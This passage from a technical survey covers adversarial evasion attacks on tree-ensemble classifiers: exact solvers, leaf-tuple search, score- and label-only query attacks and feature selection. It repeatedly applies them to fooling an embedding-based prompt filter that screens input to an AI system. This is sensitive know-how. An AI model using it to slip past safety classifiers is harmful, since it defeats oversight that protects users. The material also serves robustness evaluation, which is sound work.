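For ℓ2, the objective becomes 4 − 3p₀ − p₁ + 4p₂. For ℓ∞, the program minimises b subject to 2 − p₀ − p₁ ≤ b and 2p₂ ≤ b. With only four leaves, it is easy to check the answer by hand:

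| Leaf | Region | Leaf value | ℓ0 cost | Squared ℓ2 cost | ℓ∞ cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₀ below 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | x₀ from 1 up to 2 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | x₀ at least 2, x₁ below 1 | −1 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | x₀ at least 2, x₁ at least 1 | +2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Leaves 2 and 4 have the wrong class. Leaf 2 is closer in ℓ2 and ℓ∞, so the best attack raises x₀ from 0 to 1.

A second tree can change the answer. Suppose it is a stump that also tests whether x₀ is below 1, and outputs −0.5 if it is and −1.5 if it isn't. The program reuses p₁ for this test and needs only two more leaf variables. Raising x₀ to 1 no longer flips the class, because the total is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The attacker has to raise x₀ to 2, where the total is 2 − 1.5 = +0.5, so the smallest ℓ∞ change has doubled.

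Solvers handle such programs by branch and bound. They let each p take fractional values, which gives an easier problem whose minimum cannot be above the true one. They then pick one p, solve the problem with it fixed at 0 and at 1, and keep splitting. The size of the change in any valid solution is an upper limit on the smallest change, so the solver can discard every branch whose minimum exceeds it. The program grows only in proportion to the model, but the number of branches can grow much faster.

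### Changing one coordinate at a time

Kantchelian and colleagues' faster method uses coordinate descent to search for a fooling change that alters few coordinates, each by any amount. At each step it makes the single-coordinate change that moves the score furthest towards the other class, and it stops when the class flips.

Trying every possible change separately would be slow. In Ahmed and colleagues' filter, with up to 3,750 thresholds and 1,000 comparisons per prediction, one step would take up to about 3.75 million comparisons. Symbolic prediction avoids most of this work by going through each tree once:

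1. Start at the root and follow both branches, recording which coordinate would have to change, and to what interval, to reach each node.
2. Abandon a branch as soon as reaching it would require changing two coordinates.
3. At each leaf reached by changing one coordinate, record the coordinate, its interval and the resulting change in that tree's output.
4. Combine the records from all the trees and choose the coordinate and interval with the best total.

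One step takes time proportional to |f| log |f|, where |f| is the number of nodes in the whole model. Trying every change separately multiplies that time by roughly the number of trees.

In the two-tree example, moving x₀ to a value between 1 and 2 raises the score by 2, and moving it to 2 or more raises it by 3. The search discards leaf 3, which requires changing both coordinates. It chooses the second move and succeeds in one step. With the first tree alone, moving x₀ to 1 would be enough, but the search would still move it to 2 because it maximises the score and ignores how far a coordinate moves.

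Kantchelian and colleagues do not report how close this search comes to the exact ℓ0 minimum. The search can miss a good solution when two coordinates must change together to improve the score. It was fast enough to generate more than 11 million altered images for training.

In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) used a related search on models that detect attacks in network traffic. The search limits how far each feature may move. For each feature, it tries values just below and above up to 24 of the thresholds within reach and keeps the value with the lowest score. It goes through the features three times. Zaro then ran the exact program to check whether the search had missed changes to several features at once. On an XGBoost model with 300 trees of depth eight, both methods left the detection rate above 99%.

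That model was unusually hard to fool, but the attacker could change only 42 of its 82 features. Zaro suspects that many of the splits use the other 40. An attacker who controls an embedding directly could change every coordinate.

### Switching to a nearby leaf in a single tree

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, describe a simpler attack on a single decision tree. It starts at the input's leaf, goes up to the parent node, and searches the parent's other branch for a leaf of another class. If there is none, it goes up another level and searches again. It then changes the input so that the comparisons in the tree lead to that leaf.

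On handwritten digits, the average ℓ1 change was 1.05%, compared with about 11.5% in their attacks on other kinds of model. They could not adjust the tree attack to match that size, so the two figures do not measure relative robustness. They give no running time, but the attack only has to search one tree.

The attack is not designed to minimise the change. A leaf that is nearby in the tree may be far away in the input space, and a leaf on the other side of the root may be just across a threshold. For a single tree, checking every leaf would find the exact smallest change with little extra computation.

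In an ensemble, changing a coordinate to reach a different path in one tree also affects the other trees, as in the two-tree example. *Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) tested Feature Tweaking, an older method that also looks for alternative paths in individual trees. On random forests of 100 trees, Feature Tweaking failed to find any class-changing input in 41% to 93% of cases, depending on the dataset.

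### Moving between combinations of leaves

The leaf-tuple attack, which Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh introduced in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, considers all the trees together. A leaf tuple lists the leaf that an input reaches in each tree. The attack starts from an input that already fools the model and moves towards the original:

1. Add random noise to the original input until the class flips, then move back along a straight line as far as possible without losing the flip.
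2. Find the box where the current leaves overlap, and the point of that box closest to the original input.
3. Identify the trees whose walls stop this point from getting closer.
4. For each of these trees, list the other leaves whose boxes still overlap with the boxes from all the other trees. Each gives a new tuple that differs in one leaf.
5. Among the new tuples that still have the wrong class, move to the one closest to the original. Repeat from step 2 until none is closer.

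The full attack does this from 20 random starting points. When it gets stuck, it also tries small random jumps.

Step 3 saves most of the computation. Zhang and colleagues prove that replacing one leaf can bring the point closer only if the leaf belongs to one of those trees. On ten-class digits, the attack checked about 368 neighbouring tuples per step and took about 159 steps. One step takes about as much computation as a single prediction by the full model. Updating the stored boxes after a change takes time proportional to l log K, for K trees of depth l.

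Zhang and colleagues also prove that, when the search stops, no combination of leaves from the neighbouring tuples closer to the original is both closer and misclassified. A better solution may still exist, but it would need a leaf that appears in none of those tuples.

The table compares the average ℓ∞ distances found by the attack and by Kantchelian and colleagues' exact program on ordinary boosted trees, with all features scaled from 0 to 1.

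| Data | Coordinates | Trees, depth | Exact distance | Exact time | Leaf-tuple distance | Leaf-tuple time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 20, 5 | 0.056 | 0.08 s | 0.059 | 0.002 s | 1.05 |
| Particle collisions | 28 | 300, 8 | 0.004 | 52 min | 0.004 | 0.04 s | 1.00 |
| Forest cover | 54 | 160, 8 | 0.028 | 10 min | 0.032 | 0.04 s | 1.14 |
| Web spam | 254 | 100, 8 | 0.0008 | 27.5 s | 0.001 | 0.05 s | 1.25 |
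| Digits 2 and 6 | 784 | 1,000, 4 | 0.065 | 28.7 s | 0.097 | 0.22 s | 1.49 |
| Digits 0 to 9 | 784 | 400, 8 | 0.014 | 375 s | 0.029 | 0.24 s | 2.07 |
| Clothing images | 784 | 400, 8 | 0.013 | 15 min | 0.028 | 0.37 s | 2.15 |

The ratios are approximate, because in the four slowest cases the exact average covers only 50 inputs while the attack's average covers 500, but the attack was clearly less accurate on the data with the most coordinates. It is prudent to assume that the attack noticeably overestimates the smallest change on a 384-number embedding. The number of coordinates does not explain the exact program's running time, since its slowest case had only 28 coordinates.

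Changing one leaf at a time can miss the smallest fooling change. On the digits 2 and 6, a basic version without random jumps typically ended with 172 of the 1,000 trees at different leaves from the exact solution. Changing one coordinate at a time did worse on ten-class digits, stopping at an average ℓ2 distance of 0.229, compared with 0.108 for the basic leaf-tuple attack.

The leaf-tuple attack comes closer to the minimum on models trained to be robust, so using it alone can underestimate how much the training helped. For ten-class digits, robust training raised the exact average distance from 0.014 to 0.270, a factor of about 19. The distance measured with the attack rose from 0.029 to 0.290, a factor of 10.

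Another shortcut is to consider only boxes that contain a training example of the other class. This can be very fast on small datasets, but on the digits 2 and 6 it gave an average distance of 0.963, almost 15 times the exact average. In a space with many coordinates, the nearest box of the other class often contains no training example.

### Newer exact solvers

Recent exact solvers mostly come from research on counterfactual explanations, where the goal is to tell people the smallest change that would have altered a decision, such as the refusal of a loan. Finding that change is mathematically the same problem as finding the smallest fooling change.

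*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) replaces the mixed-integer program with a constraint program. Each numerical coordinate has one variable, the number of the interval its value falls in, instead of a 0-or-1 variable for each threshold. The solver uses a list to look up how large a change each interval requires, and it repeatedly rules out intervals that conflict with the other constraints.

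The constraint program and a newer mixed-integer program called OCEAN were tested on ten tabular datasets. With 100 trees of depth five, both solved more than 99% of cases within 15 minutes, including those on XGBoost models. On random forests that average their trees' scores, the constraint program's median time ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds across the datasets, and OCEAN's ranged from 5.8 to 61.9 seconds. Much of the difference came from the time needed to set up the problem.

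Both were slowest on an email spam dataset with 57 numerical features, the most of any dataset tested. Sentence embeddings have several times as many features, so both would probably take longer on them. The tests covered the ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, but not ℓ∞.

Khouna, Ferry and Vidal do most of the computation in advance by converting a random forest into a list of separate boxes, each with its class, and building an index for finding the nearest box of another class. With 100 trees, building the index took up to about nine minutes. Answering 1,000 queries then took 1.4 to 45 seconds, while OCEAN needed between 10 minutes and 12 hours. However, their datasets had at most 23 features, and the number of boxes can grow exponentially. They say that extracting the boxes already limits the method, which makes it unpromising for embeddings.

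Solvers for related problems handle larger models. Chandra and colleagues could usually search for glitches in ensembles of up to 1,000 trees of depth eight, with hundreds of features, in about an hour and a half. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) cites a method that combines mixed-integer programming with logical solving to measure sensitivity to chosen features in ensembles of up to 800 trees.

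### What is feasible on an embedding classifier

The leaf-tuple attack and symbolic prediction should both be practical with thousands of trees and hundreds of coordinates, because the work in each step grows slowly with the size of the model. The exact program's running time is harder to predict. It took half a minute on 1,000 trees and 784 coordinates, and Ahmed and colleagues' filter has a quarter as many trees of the same depth and half as many coordinates. But image models often repeat thresholds, which reduces the number of variables, and embedding models probably repeat them less.

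*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) points out that it can be easier to check only whether any change within a fixed budget flips the class. The outcome of every comparison with a threshold outside the budget is then known. If a coordinate's ten thresholds are spread evenly over a range of 0.2, a budget of 0.01 in either direction reaches only about one of them. In the filter, that would leave roughly 400 undecided comparisons instead of 3,750. The same program can also prove that no such change exists.

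Embeddings also raise two numerical problems. Kantchelian and colleagues' program puts a value below a threshold by moving the value 0.0001 past it. This is harmless for pixels, whose possible values are about 0.004 apart, but two embedding thresholds could be less than 0.0001 apart, and the value might then cross both. The program also does not keep the embedding's length at 1, so if the system rescales the vector after the attack, some coordinates could move back across their thresholds. An attacker should therefore run the final vector through the real system.

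### How to read a time-out

A solver that runs out of time may still bound the minimal adversarial distance. If it has found a fooling input at a distance of 0.020 and proved that none exists within 0.012, the minimal distance is between those two values. If it has found neither a fooling input nor a proof, the case stays undecided.

Zaro reports undecided cases separately. The exact program found 55 inputs that fooled the models and left 49 undecided, either because time ran out or because the solver's answer did not fool the real model. At the largest budget, XGBoost's detection rate was 99.3% if all undecided cases counted as successful attacks, and 99.7% if none did. The range is narrow only because almost all other inputs were proved safe.

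Time-outs can also make one model look more robust than another. Kantchelian and colleagues' solver had not finished after a day on a model they had hardened by training it on altered images. They gave the solver a starting solution from the fast search and reported its best result after an hour. Those distances are upper limits on the smallest fooling change, while the distances for the ordinary trees are exact, so the hardened model's advantage may be smaller than it appears.

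## How can an attacker find the decision boundary through queries alone?

An attacker who cannot inspect the trees can still submit many slightly different vectors and compare the outputs. If the outputs include scores, a random search that makes changes as large as the perturbation budget allows works well on boosted trees. If the outputs include only predicted classes, the attacker can still measure the distance to the decision boundary in different directions, though this usually takes thousands of queries. Estimating slopes from tiny changes mostly fails, which can make a fragile model look robust.

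The attacks below all require the attacker to submit vectors instead of text. Researchers have tested them on images and tabular data, but none of the datasets in this section consists of sentence embeddings.

### Estimating slopes from scores

ZOO, short for "zeroth order optimization", is a score-only attack that *ZOO* (2017) introduced for neural networks. It looks for a vector x close to the original x₀ by minimising

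‖x − x₀‖² + c · L(x)

The first term keeps the change small. L is the log probability of the original class minus that of the most likely other class, or 0 once the other class wins. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. The attack repeats four steps:

1. Pick a coordinate i at random.
2. Query the model with that coordinate raised by h = 0.0001, and again with it lowered by h.
3. Estimate the slope as the difference between the two losses, divided by 2h.
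4. Move the coordinate in the direction that reduces the total, with a step size that depends on earlier slopes.

This works well on neural networks. On handwritten digits, ZOO fooled the network on every image tried, with an average ℓ2 change of 1.50, compared with 1.48 for the white-box attack it is modelled on.

On a boosted-tree classifier, the two queries in step 2 usually reach the same leaf in every tree, so the estimated slope is exactly zero. In the earlier example with five stumps, the nearest threshold is 0.004 away, or 40 times h, so ZOO estimates a slope of zero in every coordinate.

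Estimating slopes from pairs of queries works little better on a full-size model. Suppose the 3,750 thresholds in Ahmed and colleagues' prompt filter are spread evenly over a range of 0.2 in each coordinate. The two queries for a coordinate are 0.0002 apart, so each threshold in that coordinate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of lying between them. Checking all 384 coordinates takes 768 queries and finds about four thresholds, of which only about one is on a branch that the vector takes. The estimated slope there would be misleadingly steep, because a jump of 0.05 over a distance of 0.0002 gives a slope of 250.

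A larger step h crosses more thresholds. With h = 0.005, lowering the first coordinate in the five-stump example reduces the score from 2.0 to 1.2. But the attacker is then testing whether a sizeable change helps rather than measuring a slope.

### Trying random changes of full size

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, dropped slopes altogether. Their score-only attack is a random search. The ℓ∞ version works like this:

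1. Change every coordinate by either +ε or −ε.
2. Pick a random group of coordinates and a random sign, and set their changes to +ε or −ε accordingly.
3. Query the model. Keep the new vector if it reduces the correct class's lead over the best other class, and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat until the class flips or the queries run out.

The groups shrink as the search goes on. With 10,000 queries available, their size halves after 10, 50 and 200 steps, and five more times after that.

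On images, each group is a square patch of pixels, which suits networks that process neighbouring pixels together. Embedding coordinates have no such layout, so an attacker would have to pick them at random. When Andriushchenko and colleagues did this with pixels, giving each its own random sign, the average number of queries on an image network rose from 73 to 401. Trees should not show the same increase in queries, because they do not process neighbouring coordinates together. *Symmetry Defense Against XGBoost Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2023) describes a similar attack for boosted trees, the Cube attack, which changes a random subset of coordinates at each step.

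In the five-stump example, a budget of 0.010 puts three thresholds within reach, and lowering all three coordinates by 0.010 flips the class. The random start does this one time in eight. Otherwise, each further crossing lowers the score by 0.8, so the search can find the crossings one by one. An attacker who sees only labels gets no such guidance, because the label stays the same until the third crossing.

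The search has two weaknesses on trees. It tries only the two ends of each coordinate's allowed range, so it misses low scores that occur only between two nearby thresholds. It also needs fairly precise scores. If a tree's output falls by 0.05, a probability of 0.80 falls by only about 0.008, and a service that rounds to whole percentages would often hide that change.

### Measuring the distance to the boundary

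Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, found a way to get a continuous measurement from labels alone. For a direction θ, they define

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which x₀ + λθ/‖θ‖ has a different class from x₀

The attack finds the distance from the original input to the boundary in a given direction, then looks for the direction in which that distance is shortest.

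To measure g, the attacker takes the previous distance and increases or decreases it in steps of 1% until the label changes. Bisection then narrows down the crossing point. To improve the direction, the attacker adds a small random vector u, scaled by β = 0.005, and measures the distance again. The slope estimate is

[(g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) / β] · u

Cheng and colleagues average 20 such estimates before each move, so every move takes at least 21 distance measurements, each of which takes several queries.

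The five-stump example shows why this works where ZOO fails. Suppose the attacker lowers only the three coordinates that are 0.004, 0.006 and 0.009 above their thresholds, in the proportions shown.

| Relative change to the three coordinates | Distance to the boundary (ℓ2) |
|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 0.0156 |
| 0.8 : 0.9 : 1 | 0.0141 |
| 0.6 : 0.8 : 1 | 0.0127 |
| 0.44 : 0.67 : 1 | 0.0115 |
| 0.3 : 0.6 : 1 | 0.0161 |

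The score near the original vector is constant, but the distance to the boundary changes steadily as the direction turns. The distance is shortest in the direction where the vector reaches all three thresholds at once.

The distance is not always continuous in the direction of the line. If the nearest region of the other class is a small box, a slight turn can make the line miss its corner and continue to a region much farther away. The 1% steps can also skip a narrow region. Either problem can make the attack overestimate the minimal adversarial distance.

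On LightGBM boosted trees that classify particle collisions, the average ℓ2 change fell from 0.346 after about 4,200 queries to 0.170 after 29,600. On handwritten digits, it fell only from 0.611 after 5,100 queries to 0.551 after 32,200.

Levelling off does not mean that the attack has found the smallest change. Chen and colleagues used an ℓ∞ version of it in the comparison with the exact solver on the digits 2 and 6 described earlier, and they compared the two methods on four smaller models as well:

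| Data | Coordinates | Trees | Average distance from labels | Exact average distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 10 | 4 | 0.215 | 0.201 | 1.07 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 20 | 0.060 | 0.047 | 1.28 |
| IJCNN benchmark | 22 | 60 | 0.047 | 0.031 | 1.52 |
| RNA sequences | 8 | 80 | 0.053 | 0.034 | 1.56 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 784 | 1,000 | 0.168 | 0.064 | 2.63 |

The overestimate rises with the number of trees in every row, but not with the number of coordinates. The five datasets differ in too many ways to establish the cause, but a plausible explanation is that more trees create more small regions for the search to miss.

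Later versions need fewer queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes SignOpt, which records only whether the distance to the boundary grows or shrinks after each random change of direction. The attacker can find this out with one query by checking the label at the old distance in the new direction.

### Probing the boundary from a point on it

HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, introduced, also uses only labels. It starts from a misclassified vector, which could be the embedding of a text from the other class, and works inwards:

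1. Bisect between this vector and the original to find a misclassified point very close to the boundary.
2. Take many tiny random steps from that point and record which ones stay misclassified.
3. Average the random directions, counting the misclassified ones as positive and the others as negative. The result points roughly into the region of the wrong class.
4. Move in that direction, halving the step until the new point is misclassified.
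5. Bisect towards the original again, and repeat.

On a tree ensemble, the boundary near such a point is usually a flat surface where one coordinate equals a threshold. A good estimate in step 3 therefore points mainly along that coordinate. Step 4 pushes the coordinate further past its threshold, and the bisection in step 5 then brings all the other coordinates closer to their original values. This can continue until another flat piece of the boundary blocks further progress.

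The estimate is noisy when there are many coordinates. For a flat wall, d coordinates and B random steps, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the correct direction is about

√(r / (1 + r)), where r = 2B / (πd)

A cosine of 1 would be a perfect estimate. The accuracy depends on the ratio of samples to coordinates, so if the embedding has eight times as many coordinates, an attacker needs eight times as many samples for the same accuracy.

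Chen, Jordan and Wainwright start with 100 samples and increase the number in proportion to the square root of the round number. They allow up to 25,000 queries per image. On one network for small colour photographs, the median ℓ2 change fell from 0.56 after 1,000 queries to 0.21 after 5,000 and 0.13 after 20,000. They prove that a version of the method with exact gradients converges, but the proof assumes a smooth score with a non-zero gradient at the boundary, which tree ensembles do not have.

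### Three attacks on the same XGBoost models

Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, ran ZOO, HopSkipJump and Square Attack on XGBoost and random forests, using one dataset of phishing web addresses and three of network traffic. They standardised every feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then tested ten ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.30 standard deviations. They ran each attack on 300 test inputs, except HopSkipJump, which they ran on 120 because it was slower.

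They summarise the results with a robustness index, the model's accuracy under attack averaged over all budgets up to the largest:

RI = (1/ε_max) ∫ Acc(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε_max

An index of 0.36 means the model classified 36% of the inputs correctly, averaged over the budgets. A stronger attack gives a lower index, and even the lowest measured index is only an upper limit on the model's score against the best possible attack.

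| Data (features) | Model | Accuracy without attack | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing (48) | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| Phishing (48) | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| UNSW-NB15 (43) | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| UNSW-NB15 (43) | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (10) | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
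| NF-ToN-IoT (10) | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
| HIKARI-2021 (83) | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |
| HIKARI-2021 (83) | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |

ZOO barely affects XGBoost on the phishing data, but Square Attack brings the same model down to 0.362. XGBoost beats the random forest on all four datasets under ZOO but on only one under Square Attack, so the choice of attack changes which model looks better. When Rajhans and Khawarey repeated the experiment with five random seeds, the average gap between the two attacks on XGBoost stayed between 0.53 and 0.58 on every dataset.

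ZOO did not fail for lack of queries. It made 20(d + 1) queries per input at each budget, or 980 on the phishing data, while Square Attack made 150. When Rajhans and Khawarey increased the share of phishing features that ZOO examined from 12% to 100%, XGBoost's index stayed at 0.970. Increasing the number of steps from 20 to 200 left it at 0.920. The random forest's index fell slightly in both tests. On UNSW-NB15, examining more features lowered XGBoost's index from 0.964 to 0.852, still far above Square Attack's 0.299.

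They conclude that the failure is intrinsic to XGBoost's step-shaped score. This is convincing for slopes measured over tiny distances, but neither test varied the distance between the two points ZOO compares, which is the setting most likely to matter. Their version of ZOO also compares each value only with a slightly higher one, so it misses thresholds just below the original value.

HopSkipJump ran for eight rounds with 20 samples each, or 160 samples plus the bisection queries, while its default settings would have used about 1,600 samples over eight rounds. Its weaker results therefore do not show that labels are inherently much less useful than scores. Rajhans and Khawarey suggest that it does worse with more features. Its gap to Square Attack on XGBoost was smallest with 10 features but largest with 43 rather than 83, so the number of features is not the only cause.

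The phishing figures are a poor guide to embeddings for another reason. Rajhans and Khawarey describe the features as taking two or three values, although some, such as URL length, clearly take more. After standardisation, the two values of a yes-or-no feature are at least two standard deviations apart, so a budget of 0.30 cannot cross a threshold halfway between them. The attacks must have relied on features with more values or on thresholds very close to a data value. Embedding coordinates, by contrast, vary continuously and can lie at any distance from a threshold.

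### A label-only attack made for tabular data

*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) adapts boundary search to data that mix numbers and categories. The attack makes larger and larger random changes until the label flips, then bisects to find the boundary. Finally, it moves one feature at a time back towards its original value and keeps each move that leaves the input misclassified.

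The attack was run on five ordinary tabular datasets, with a step size of 0.1 and at most ten iterations. Against XGBoost, it succeeded on 95.8% of inputs for credit card approval, 96.4% for forest cover, and 100% for Titanic passengers, a balance scale and tic-tac-toe.

These rates are a poor measure of the models' robustness because the results table omits the sizes of the changes. An attacker can flip almost any classifier's prediction with a large enough change, and the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model in the comparison, including logistic regression. Kazoom and colleagues also count iterations, not queries, and one iteration can involve several queries.

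The attack also probably needs more than labels. It ranks the features by their SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. People normally compute these from the model's scores or its trees. An attacker with only labels would need another way to rank the features, such as training a substitute model. The paper describes a version for tables combined with embeddings but doesn't test it on any of the five datasets.

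### What to expect with 384 or more coordinates

Square Attack with random groups of coordinates is the most promising score-only method for an embedding classifier. If the coordinates average about 0.05 in size, their typical standard deviation is at most about 0.05, so a budget of 0.30 standard deviations allows an ℓ∞ change of at most about 0.015. This is close to the range where Square Attack did well on tabular data. We don't know how many queries it would need, but 150 is probably too few to explore 384 coordinates properly.

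HopSkipJump would need many more samples than Rajhans and Khawarey used. With 20 samples per round, the formula above gives a cosine of about 0.46 for 48 coordinates but only 0.18 for 384. Reaching 0.46 would take 160 samples per round for 384 coordinates and 640 for 1,536.

For Cheng and colleagues' method, the known worst-case limits on the number of iterations grow in proportion to the number of coordinates if the distance function is smooth, and to the square of that number if the function has kinks, as it does for trees. Going from 48 to 384 coordinates could therefore require up to 64 times as many iterations. If the overestimate depends on the number of trees, a model with 250 trees would have a ratio between the 1.6 and 2.6 in the table above.

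ZOO with its default h should find almost no adversarial examples for an embedding classifier, for the reasons given earlier, so withstanding this attack would not be evidence of robustness.

### What a sound query-based test includes

An evaluator should run at least one attack that makes full-size changes and one that uses only labels, on the same inputs. An input counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. Averaging the attacks' success rates, or reporting each separately, hides the inputs on which one attack succeeds and another fails.

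The budget should count every query, including those for bisection and for choosing a step size. Reporting results at several budgets, such as 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries, helps because a success rate that is still rising at the largest budget shows the test stopped too early. Random searches also need several restarts. To test networks trained for robustness, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack 50 times per image, with up to 20,000 queries each time.

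The report should give the size of the changes, the norm used to measure them, and the spread of the features. For embeddings, the evaluator should measure the changes after any rescaling to length 1.

An evaluator who owns the model should not rely on queries alone. The leaf-tuple attack is fast enough to run on every input, and the exact solver can check a smaller sample. If either finds much smaller changes than the query attacks did, the query results show only how hard the model is to attack within that query budget, not how robust it is.

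## Which embedding coordinates does an attacker change, and how many are enough?

Attacks on a tree ensemble tend to change the same small share of the features. On image and tabular data, an attack that could change only about a sixth of the features still flipped roughly 90% of the inputs that a full search could flip. Nobody appears to have measured this share for sentence embeddings. Experiments on embeddings have instead measured how few coordinates a classifier needs, and the main one used a linear classifier rather than trees.

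### Finding the fewest coordinates

An attacker who wants to change as few coordinates as possible has to minimise the ℓ0 norm. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, show that this is easy if the model consists only of stumps. Each stump tests one coordinate, so the ensemble score is a sum of separate contributions, one per coordinate. To lower the score, the attacker takes three steps:

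1. For each coordinate, find the value that lowers its contribution the most.
2. Sort the coordinates by the size of that drop.
3. Change them in that order until the class flips.

No other set of the same size can lower the score further. In the earlier five-stump example, the attacker must change at least three coordinates, and any three are enough.

Under the ℓ2 norm, the problem is NP-complete even for stumps. All the coordinates share one perturbation budget, so the attacker has to work out which threshold crossings change the classifier's score enough to justify the perturbation they use. With deeper trees, even the ℓ0 problem is NP-complete, so the attacker has to use the exact solver or the one-coordinate-at-a-time search described earlier.

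A reasonable ℓ0 budget is also hard to choose. Kantchelian and colleagues allowed changes to 28 of 784 pixels, the length of the image's diagonal, because changing so few pixels cannot make a handwritten 2 look like a 6. People cannot look at an embedding and judge whether its meaning has changed, so this argument does not work for embedding coordinates.

### Ranking coordinates by importance

A simpler approach is to rank the coordinates by importance and change the top few. One common ranking scores each coordinate by adding up the gain, as defined in the first section, of every split in the model that tests it. The ranking is the same for every text.

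SHAP values give a separate ranking for each text. Let v(S) be the average score when the coordinates in a set S keep the text's values and the others take values from a sample of background texts. The SHAP value of coordinate i is the average of

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

over all the orders in which one could add the coordinates, where S holds those that come before i. The SHAP values of a text add up to the difference between its score and the average score. A program called TreeSHAP computes them exactly from the trees.

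For a stump, the SHAP value is its output for the text minus its average output. If half of all texts lie above each threshold in the five-stump example, all five coordinates have a SHAP value of 0.4, so they tie in the ranking even though their distances to the thresholds range from 0.004 to 0.030. If only a fifth of texts lie above one of the thresholds, that coordinate's SHAP value rises to 0.64, but crossing the threshold still lowers the score by 0.8.

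Neither ranking reflects how close a coordinate's value is to a threshold. An attacker with a budget of ε needs to know how far the score can fall when a coordinate moves by at most ε. Anyone who has the trees can compute this by trying the thresholds within ε of the current value. SHAP values also shift as the input moves, as Rajhans and Khawarey found, so a ranking made at the start of an attack can become outdated.

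Feature rankings are more useful to an attacker who does not have the trees. In *Feature Importance Guided Attack*, Gressel, Hegde and colleagues (2021) assume the attacker knows the features and their average values in each class, but not the model. The attack uses labelled data to rank the features by importance, then moves the top n by a fixed percentage towards the other class's average. Its average success rate was 94% against five kinds of model, including XGBoost, on four phishing datasets and one financial dataset.

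This attack would need a different step size on embeddings. Many embedding coordinates are near zero, so changing one by a percentage of its value barely moves it. A fixed fraction of the coordinate's standard deviation would work better.

Researchers disagree about whether to target important features. According to Gressel and colleagues, Ballet and colleagues had earlier argued for changing only the less important ones so that the changes are harder to notice. That matters for a loan application that a clerk may read, but it matters little for embeddings, because nobody reads their coordinates.

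Kazoom and colleagues choose features at random, with probabilities proportional to their absolute SHAP values. They also weight their distance measure by the same values, so changes to influential features count as larger. Their distances are therefore not comparable with ordinary ℓ2 distances.

### Repeated attacks on one model

Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, used the exact solver to create 10,000 fooling inputs for each of two datasets, handwritten digits and web spam. Fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of those inputs. They used this pattern to speed up later attacks on the same model:

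1. Attack 100 inputs with the full search and count how often each feature changes.
2. Keep the 5% of features that change most often, and test on another 100 inputs how often a search limited to them misses a fooling input.
3. If the test cannot show with 90% confidence that the miss rate is below 25%, expand the set to 10%, 20%, 30% and finally 40% of the features.
4. For each new input, hold all other features fixed and delete every branch that the input can then no longer reach.

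The search then runs on much smaller trees. Any fooling input it finds also fools the full model, because the deleted branches don't affect that input's score. If the search finds none, there may still be a fooling input that changes one of the fixed features. A mixed version runs the full search whenever the restricted search fails.

Cascioli and colleagues tested ten datasets with 33 to 784 features, using only ℓ∞ budgets. The selected set held 17% of the features on average. Across all models, the restricted search was 9 times as fast as the full search and found a fooling input in 90% of the cases where one existed. The mixed version was 4 times as fast and missed none that the full search could find. On XGBoost alone, the average speedup was 4.7 times for the restricted search and 2.7 times for the mixed version.

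The table shows some of the results for XGBoost with the exact solver. Times are for 10,000 inputs.

| Data | Features | Share selected | Full search | Restricted search | Mixed search | Success of restricted search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 784 | 8.8% | 24 min | 3.4 min | 4.7 min | 96% |
| Clothing images | 784 | 14.6% | 1.5 h | 18.5 min | 23 min | 96% |
| Web spam | 254 | 7.2% | 24 min | 4.3 min | 6.6 min | 91% |
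| Motor faults | 48 | 33.8% | 30 min | 12.8 min | 14.4 min | 93% |
| Particle collisions | 33 | 18.0% | 3.3 h | 48 min | 1.8 h | 80% |

These models had only 50 trees, which partly explains why the exact solver was so much faster than in the earlier comparisons. Cascioli and colleagues also used Veritas, an approximate search that looks for the most confident misclassification within a fixed budget. It took 48 seconds for 10,000 digits without restrictions. On four datasets it was 25 to 60 times as fast as the leaf-tuple attack, with the same success rate. This makes it a good first choice for testing a model at a fixed budget, but it is less suited to measuring the minimal adversarial distance. Restricting the features can inflate that distance, because reaching the closest adversarial input may require changing one of the fixed features.

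If the 17% average held for embeddings, an attacker would need to change about 65 of 384 coordinates, or 261 of 1,536. The true share may be higher, because every embedding coordinate varies from text to text and can be useful to the trees. In digit images, many pixels at the edge are black in almost every example, so testing them helps the trees little. But the selected set has to work for thousands of inputs, and a single input may need far fewer changes.

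### How few coordinates carry a class

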